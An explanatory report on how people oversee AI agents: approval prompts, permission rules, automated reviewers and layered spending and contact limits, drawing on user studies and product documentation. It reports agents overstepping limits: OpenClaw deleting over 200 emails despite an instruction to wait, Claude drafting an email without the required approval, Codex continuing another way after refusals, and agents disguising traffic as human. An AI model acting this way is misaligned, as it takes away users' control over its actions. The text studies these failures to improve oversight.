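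The objection about what failed matters most for AI agents, because the person answering an *ask* request has to catch the agent's mistakes. The nuclear experiment suggests that trained crews can keep track of their work while a good system assists them, but it offers little reassurance that people will catch an agent's mistakes. In their earlier paper on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the laboratory findings might hold for simple work that people can learn in a few hours. An office manager who started using an agent last month has had about as much training in supervising it as the laboratory students had in their tasks.

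### Checking the work of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested how people oversee Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in whenever they liked. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting tuna appetisers from a recipe site in five of ten, and working out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, which was the most common mistake in that task. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

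The second study compared three ways to summarise finished work. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price.

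The third study gave 12 new people a display that combined the full record with requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary record. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People who caught an error took less time with the new display, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

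One likely reason is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent's record listed as met, even when the record was wrong. An approval screen that only repeats the agent's account can't reveal a mistake in that account. The surveyors' manager needs to see the invoice and the original order alongside the agent's summary.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a web agent on pages with dark patterns. These are designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when they supervised the agent than when they did the task themselves. They often avoided it by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, without having identified the dark pattern.

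When asked whether they had been aware of a dark pattern, participants answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising an agent and 59% of the time when working alone. As supervisors, they focused on what the agent was doing, and several looked only at the product it had selected. Thirteen participants had to guess why it had made its choices.

However, participants almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. A prompt can therefore bring back attention that people can't maintain by watching continuously, but they still won't know what they missed. For example, a manager who carefully checks the proposed room won't know about the cheaper one on the next page.

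### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked more closely at how checking goes wrong. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible failure, which the supplied tests detected and a comment explained. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

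In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They rarely failed because they hadn't checked at all:

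| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular risks | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, where people ran the old example again or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In five cases, the proof of the mistake was on the screen and the participant didn't recognise it.

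Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Success rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. Many people would therefore sincerely answer yes to "Are you sure?" on an approval screen when they were wrong.

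Two other signs were better at showing whether someone had caught a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so a minimum reading time might only make people wait. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught.

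More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, as Bainbridge would have expected. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The best person to approve an agent's work is therefore someone who knows the work well, even if someone else uses the agent more.

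A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up, a manager who catches an agent's mistake may soon go back to approving its work routinely.

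The effects of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect more often. Practice could explain part of the improvement. Even so, the surveyors could, with little effort, show the manager each month which approved payments turned out to be wrong and what would have revealed each error.

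The tasks were short and had planted defects, and one participant said the low stakes made them put in less effort. People might check real payments more carefully, but they would also have many more to check, with no researcher watching.

### Where the comparison with cars and aircraft breaks down

The office agent affects its manager much as the autopilot affects a pilot. The manager stops doing the work, loses track of its details, comes to expect correct results and may eventually forget how to do the work. The two situations differ in how much time the person has to respond and in how the machine fails.

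In most tasks, an agent can safely stop and wait for an answer, unlike a car at speed or an aircraft in flight. An unsent email, for example, can stay in the drafts folder for days. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and for an office agent it usually is. The manager can use the pause to open the original documents or phone a colleague, which the Air France crew could not do. So the research on takeover times has little relevance to approving a payment with a week to spare. It is more relevant to tasks with short deadlines, such as booking a room that the owner will hold for only forty minutes.

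A pause helps only if the person uses it to find out more. The participants in the coding study could have spent longer on each task, but in most cases they submitted defective code after about six minutes, confident that it was finished.

Agents are worse than autopilots in that they often fail silently. When Flight 447's autopilot disconnected, the pilots knew they had to fly the aircraft. An agent that misreads a refund produces as neat a summary as one that reads it correctly. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a language model can't raise an alarm about a mistake it hasn't detected.

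Separate software can catch some of these mistakes, for example by comparing an invoice with the order, or a letter's recipient with the client named in the attached file. Where no simple comparison exists, a second model can look for decisions that need a person's attention. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring, including on cases much like the silent defects, in which code passed all its existing tests but didn't match its documentation. Organising the evidence helped the monitoring model find the relevant passages in most settings. The person can then check a particular passage, which is easier than searching a long record for anything odd.

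### When to ask and when to use a limit or a delay

Asking for approval reduces the number of mistakes, but it does not limit how bad the remaining ones can be. Suppose the surveyors' agent submits 250 payments in a quarter, five of them wrong, and the manager catches 40% of the errors, about the rate in the coding study. Three wrong payments go through, and each could be for £50 or £5,000. A fixed limit of £200 per payment caps each loss at that amount, even if nobody checks the payments.

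The manager in this example also sees 49 correct requests for every wrong one, which can teach them to approve requests without reading them. Suppose the software automatically approves small payments to known suppliers and sends the manager only the 20 that are unusually large or go to someone new. If three of the five errors are among those 20, about one request in seven is wrong, and the manager has a reason to read each one. The limit contains the damage from the other two errors.

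Asking works best when requests are rare, the person can see the evidence, and the person knows something that the agent doesn't. That leads to different choices for each dimension:

| Dimension | When asking protects | What to use otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | The agent proposes one clear task | A fixed list of tasks and triggers |
| Contact | The message is short and goes to a stranger or the public | A list of approved recipients |
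| Disclosure | One identifiable item goes to one recipient | A separate run for each client, with access to that client's file only |
| Spending | The payment is unusual, and the order is on the screen | A cumulative limit |
| Commitments | The screen shows the full cost and the terms for leaving | *Never* for leases and loans |
| Deletion | The agent wants to remove a few files that the manager knows | A trash folder that keeps files for months |

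Asking the manager is most useful for contact with strangers and for new tasks. The manager can read a whole email in a minute and knows better than the agent whether the firm wants to send it. Asking is least useful for disclosure, because people tend to approve whatever they believe the task requires, as in the data-sharing experiment by Wu and colleagues. Restricting which files each run can open doesn't depend on the manager noticing anything.

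Delaying an agent's action is better than asking someone to approve it when people are likely to notice a mistake later without being asked. Few managers could say whether "site_survey_final_2" is safe to delete, but a colleague who needs the file next month will notice that it is gone. The trash folder therefore has to keep files longer than the usual gap between uses. For payments, a delay helps if the supplier or a bookkeeper will see the details before the money leaves.

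The manager also needs to stay in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The surveyors could have the manager process one batch of invoices a month without the agent, starting from the original orders and emails. This takes an afternoon and reminds the manager what a normal invoice looks like and which suppliers tend to overcharge.

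## How settings are enforced and how people use them

A spending limit or a *never* setting protects the surveyors only if software enforces it regardless of what the model does. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, relied on an instruction instead. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). It then deleted more than 200 emails from her larger main inbox.

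Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. In the post that Willison quotes, she says she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Her screenshots show the agent issuing a command to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to hold, the software replaces older parts with a summary, and the summary apparently left out Yue's instruction. A larger inbox produces more text, which would explain why the test inbox hadn't revealed the problem.

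Had software outside the model held every deletion for approval, it would have stopped the first one even after the model lost the instruction.

### From a rule to a decision

To enforce a setting, software has to turn a rule that people understand into decisions about particular tool calls. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that does this, a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The agent and the services communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A rule takes effect in four steps:

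1. The user chooses *allow*, *ask* or *never* for a consequence described in plain words, such as deleting something.
2. When the agent connects to a service, the service sends a list of its tools with their names, descriptions and required inputs. A language model labels each tool by what it can do, what sensitive data it handles and whether it affects other people.
3. Each time the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks up the tool's labels and the rules that apply to them. If several rules apply, it uses the strictest.
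4. The proxy passes the call on, asks the user or blocks it. It also asks if no rule applies or if the model was unsure of the label.

The surveyors' manager could therefore set deletion to *ask* without knowing that the firm's drive calls its tool "purge item".

Labelling is the weakest step. Yan had three people label 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, and used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's full set of actions matched the people's for 69% of tools, and its main action matched for 90%. Simpler methods did worse. Across all 120 tools, keyword search matched the full set for 43%, compared with 72.5% for the model.

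Yan then simulated a *never* rule for each kind of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the rate of unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the model's confidence was rarely low, even when its labels were wrong, and only 3 of the 120 labels fell below the confidence threshold.

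Yan concludes that the mapping isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The surveyors could have someone check the labels when they connect a new service, since the proxy stores them for later calls. But each label applies to a whole tool, so if one tool can both rename and delete files, the proxy treats the two actions alike.

### Policies, rules and reviewing models

Checks outside the agent are much older than language models. KAoS, which Bradshaw and colleagues developed for software agents and robots, already had them in the early 2000s. An administrator wrote policies that permitted, forbade or required actions, using a shared formal vocabulary of actions and circumstances. The software looked for conflicts between policies. Separate components intercepted and checked each agent's actions, so the limits didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But someone first had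 to describe every relevant action in the formal vocabulary, which is harder for an office agent that may gain new tools every week.

Today's rule-based checks use the same principle with simpler rules. Claude Code, for example, compares a call with the tools, commands, folders and web domains that its users have listed. The same call under the same rules always gets the same result, and anyone can find out which rule applied. But a rule against deleting files applies equally to the duplicate that the manager wanted to remove and the only copy of the site photographs.

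A model-based reviewer, a second model that reads the user's request and the proposed call and judges whether the request covers the call, can often make that distinction. However, it may judge the same call differently on different occasions. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, ran its test cases repeatedly to find such inconsistencies, which usually meant that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

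Products generally apply fixed rules first and send the remaining cases to a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit those in its project folder without review. A reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

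Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a similar order. Calls on an approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox if possible, and the rest go to the reviewer. A sandbox limits which files and networks a program can reach. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the reviewer replaces the person who would otherwise approve actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this doesn't make the sandbox larger.

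The sandbox lets most actions run without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

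### What research proposals and products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It looks for three qualities in each system: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Every system addressed at least one, but none fully achieved all three.

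Twelve of the systems reduce the user's effort. Six accept rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the request and its context, and one, the predictor by Wu and colleagues, learns from earlier answers. Eleven systems have some formal basis for their rules. Twelve systems enforce their rules without AI, three of them by asking the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The surveyors would need to change or withdraw permissions whenever a client left or a member of staff changed jobs.

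Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were better at letting users change their choices, but they mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer with little user control:

- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, which the chat mode couldn't do.
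- Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept folder permissions in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to withdraw them within the app.
- Claude's chatbot sometimes acted without asking when a tool was set to "Needs approval".

In the chatbot example, Claude created an email draft, and the record of the tool call marked approval as unnecessary. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but a manager who chose *ask* would expect Claude to ask first. The only way to prevent Claude from acting without asking was to block the tool. The researchers couldn't inspect the products' internal workings, and the companies may have changed them since.

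### An experiment with user-written rules

Writing rules in advance should give users firmer control than answering one prompt after another. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for.

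Yan compared three designs:

- In the approval group, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- In the reviewer group, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the 44 participants. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions.
- In the rules group, 35 people first chose *allow*, *ask* or *never* for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

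The rules group blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the approval group and 54% in the reviewer group. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that the rules group trailed the approval group by 20.1 percentage points and the reviewer group by 14.5. Only the gap with the approval group remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

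The comparison with the reviewer group doesn't show how well a model would judge overreach, because in this test the model never blocked anything. People made the final decision on all seven overreaching actions, and the model only spared them eight routine prompts.

The rules group blocked so few overreaching actions because most of its rules left the decision to participants when an action came up. Of the 140 rules, 114 were *ask*, 16 were *never* and 10 were *allow*. The group faced 245 overreaching actions (35 people × 7). The *never* rules blocked 31 and the *allow* rules let 15 run. The *ask* rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133, so 148 ran in total.

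The rules group also had the highest approval rate for every overreaching action:

| Overreaching action | Approval group | Reviewer group | Rules group, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
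| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen *never* for private information, for example, didn't get a question about private messages, so the people who saw that question were probably more willing to say yes. But this can't explain the whole result, because 54% of all 35 people in the rules group let the assistant read private messages, still more than in the other groups.

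The airport call is a doubtful case of overreach, since nearly everyone was happy with it, but leaving it out doesn't improve the rules group's result. In that group, about 55% of the remaining overreaching actions ran, compared with 32% in the approval group and 40% in the reviewer group.

Of the 35 people, 31 chose *ask* for spending, 31 for sending or publishing, 29 for deletion and 23 for private information. The published totals imply that only one person chose *never* for deletion. *Ask* was a reasonable choice for the first three categories, because each included both required and overreaching actions. For private information, *never* would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, but people had no way of knowing this in advance, and only ten chose it.

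People also approved things they had earlier rejected in principle. Before the simulated day began, everyone answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group said the assistant should never do something and later got a prompt about it, and in 24 of them the person approved it. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but the experiment didn't record why they approved.

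Writing rules didn't clearly save time either. The rules group answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the approval group, but once Yan included the time spent writing rules, the difference in total time was too uncertain to count as a saving. A longer day would probably favour rules, since people write them only once. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a user's feeling of control is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

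The experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, because the rules group also differed in when it made decisions, how broad those decisions were and which prompts it saw. More specific categories, such as "messages to people I already know", might have led to fewer *ask* rules. Yan added people to the rules group later, so the groups weren't fully random, but the gaps were slightly larger among the 94 people from the original random assignment. Nobody's own money or data was at stake, and 18 prompts are too few to wear many people out, so the approval group might have done much worse after a week.

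The result is still a good reason not to treat *ask* as a cautious middle setting. Yan suggests that a permission screen show examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often prompts would appear. After repeated approvals, the software could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it.

### What users of programming agents do

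Programmers see far more prompts than Yan's participants did. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are routine, and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users are more critical of bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

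Many users also bypass permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. These rules are often very broad. For instance, a rule that covers any Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

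In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, more experienced users approved everything automatically more often, but they also interrupted Claude more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between the user's message and the point where it stops.

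Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some gave more than one answer, and people probably overstate their care. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking every request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

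However, 76.6% of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. The surveyors' agent couldn't do its job without that access, so an office would need to limit which mail it can read.

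A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the surveyors' manager refuses a payment to a caterer, the agent needs to know whether to find a cheaper caterer or stop arranging lunch.

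For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. Some developers spent a lot of time setting limits in advance, while others used the defaults. The developers planned work with the agent, divided it into small tasks and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agent work. Small tasks may have made watching unnecessary. In the later survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work. Practice may have changed between the two studies, or the two groups may have differed.

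### Fatigue or skilled supervision

Anthropic interprets its usage data as showing that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's internal figures are consistent with this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

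The usage data would look much the same if people had grown tired of prompts. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the next prompt, but someone who has switched prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be the same corrections made in a different way. Not all interruptions are about mistakes, either. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People with 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

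A better test is whether people catch dangerous actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Even so, the decline is consistent with fatigue and hard to explain as growing skill.

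The two readings probably describe different parts of the work. People pay little attention to individual prompts, and even less as prompts accumulate, but many still question plans, steer the agent and check results. None of these studies measured whether experienced users who interrupt more also prevent more harm. Interrupting also helps little when an action is quick and permanent. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a surveyor's agent could email the wrong client in much less time.

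### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Providers are increasingly using models to answer prompts in place of people. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Cursor has made its reviewer the default for new users. These are the error rates the companies have published:

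| Reviewer and test | Unsafe actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 real actions by staff | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not applicable |
| Codex, real requests that users had approved | Not applicable | 0.9% |
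| Codex, artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | Not applicable |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because each company used its own cases. The 17% for real overreach is only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. Anthropic published that figure before the August tests and has since changed the reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption, but they don't give a miss rate.

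In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer did far better than people, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands without declining during a session. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users may have chosen their mode to suit the work.

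A careful person could still do better than these reviewers. Anthropic recommends that users keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a reviewer does not guarantee security. Nearly all the published tests involve programming, and a model that can detect a dangerous shell command may be much worse at detecting a wrong fee in a letter to a client.

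Claude Code therefore applies users' fixed rules before a call reaches the reviewer, except for very broad *allow* rules, which it sets aside in auto mode. The surveyors could do the same, applying their fixed limits first and leaving the remaining routine actions to a reviewer. The manager would then get only a few questions, such as whether to write to a new caterer.

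## Who should set each dimension

Suppose the surveyors' manager wants the agent to pay a £600 deposit for a summer party for clients. The firm allows £200 per payment, and the provider's software asks for approval before every purchase. The manager knows what the party is for, the firm will lose the money if the party is cancelled, and the provider knows how often its model misreads cancellation terms. All three have a good reason to control the agent's spending, but they want different settings.

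### What each party knows

A provider sees its model fail across many customers. Anthropic could pay for its large test of how people respond to dangerous commands, which no surveying firm could. But a provider knows little about any one office, and it has a commercial interest in people using agents more. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it also promoted the feature by reporting that business users who adopted it shipped about 25% more code changes.

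The deployer knows the work and usually bears the consequences of mistakes. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that ExxonMobil should not give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. However, a firm may be careless about losses that fall on strangers, and it can't inspect how the model behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem for business agents such as HubSpot's, where the platform in turn can't foresee every use. A deployer also has less control when its agent deals with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues note that it must then rely on shared rules, and that on the open internet there may be no common authority.

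The user knows the purpose of the task. For example, a manager ordering lunch may be the only one who knows that it is meant as an apology to a client and that the cheapest sandwiches won't do. But users get tired of answering prompts, and users who are employees are often making decisions about the firm's money and colleagues' private data.

Third parties bear some of the harm but have no say in the settings. They can block a sender or ask an agent's owner to leave them alone, but only if they can tell who or what is contacting them. For 21 of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of disclosing AI use by default. Six agents explicitly used browser labels and network addresses that make their web traffic look human.

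A regulator can protect third parties and bind every firm, including one that would lose business by being careful when its competitors are not. But its rules have to suit hospitals as well as surveyors, and they take years to change.

When an agent acts, it has information that nobody else has, such as an ambiguous reply it has just read. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. But an agent can miss its own mistakes, and prompt injection can take over its behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to rely on an agent's decision to stop, but not on its judgement that it should have more freedom.

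### How ceilings combine

Each of these parties can set its own limit, which the parties below it may only tighten, so they don't have to agree on one value. The software applies the strictest limit, which is the lowest figure for amounts and, for lists of permitted items, only the entries that appear on every list.

| Limit | Provider | Firm | Manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | *Ask* | *Allow* | *Allow* | *Ask* |
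| Amount per payment | None | £200 | £150 | £150 |
| Recipients of email | Anyone | Six clients and three caterers | Six clients | Six clients |
| End of permission | None | 31 December | Friday | Friday |

The manager therefore can't approve the £600 deposit, even if prompted to. The request has to go to whoever set the £200 limit, and that person can make an exception for one payment without raising the limit.

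Duties, unlike permissions, add up. If the provider requires a log and the firm requires a label on every email, the agent has to do both, and a user who switched either off would loosen a control. A duty can conflict with a ceiling, for instance if the firm requires a confirmation email to someone the agent may not contact. The agent should then leave the email as a draft and tell the firm about the conflict.

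Applying the strictest rule has a drawback, because it gives every party a veto. If four parties each independently block 5% of useful actions, the agent can complete only about 81% of them (0.95⁴). Staff who are blocked too often may move the work to a personal account, where none of the firm's limits apply. Each party should therefore set a limit only where it knows something the others don't or bears a loss they would ignore.

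A default applies until someone chooses another value, so it most affects people who never open the settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it gave more freedom to the agents of users who had never chosen a mode. It did not change defaults that administrators had fixed, and at first it kept the mode optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review it. Administrators can also turn the mode off for everyone. Other providers should also, at a minimum, never let a new default replace a stricter value that someone has chosen.

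### The surveyors' settings

The firm should set most of the office agent's ceilings, because it pays for most of the mistakes and can apply one limit to all its staff:

| Dimension | The firm's ceiling | The manager's choice below it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | A list of permitted triggers, each with an end date | Which listed tasks to schedule, and when |
| Contact | A list of recipients, *ask* for new addresses, *never* for public posts | Which listed people to include in a task, and whether to approve a new address |
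| Reading and disclosure | No access to salaries, and one client's file per run | Which client's file a run opens |
| Spending | £200 per payment and a monthly total | A lower budget for a particular task |
| Commitments | *Never* for leases and loans, *ask* for bookings with a cancellation fee | Whether to approve each booking |
| Deletion | A trash folder that only a person can empty | Which folders the agent may tidy |

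The provider mainly sets a cautious default for each row. It can also add a temporary ceiling when it discovers a fault. For example, if it learns that its model often misreads refund terms, it can require approval for all non-refundable bookings until it has fixed the problem. The agent can change any *allow* to *ask* when something looks wrong.

Third parties should have more say over contact and disclosure than over the other dimensions. If a caterer asks the agent to stop writing, it should stop, even if the firm and the manager have allowed it to write. A client can't avoid an invoice this way, since a person at the firm can still send it. The colleagues described in the salary sheet have more at stake than the manager, so the firm should consult them before it gives an agent access to the file. Data-protection law also limits what the firm may choose.

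A self-employed surveyor has no colleague to refuse a bad idea, but could set a ceiling in advance and have the software wait a day before raising it. The delay would stop the surveyor from making an impulsive exception while reading a persuasive message.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

The companies that train the models set rules about whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of developers who build on its models, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI combines a few fixed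 rules with many adjustable defaults to leave developers and users as much freedom as safety allows.

This order and layered ceilings can produce different results. Suppose the surveyors' firm, acting as the developer, configures the agent to confirm every booking by email, but the manager tells it not to email anyone today. Under OpenAI's order, the developer's instruction prevails. Under layered ceilings, the manager's ban prevails because it is stricter. Letting the ban prevail is usually better for actions that affect outsiders, since the firm can send a confirmation late but can't take back an unwanted one.

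The *Model Spec* also requires the agent and the user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*. The scope defines which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks the assistant to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, then asks the user to confirm.

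OpenAI wants such scopes recorded in a partly structured form, with fields for permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can check them. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not go outside the scope even when this seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to them.

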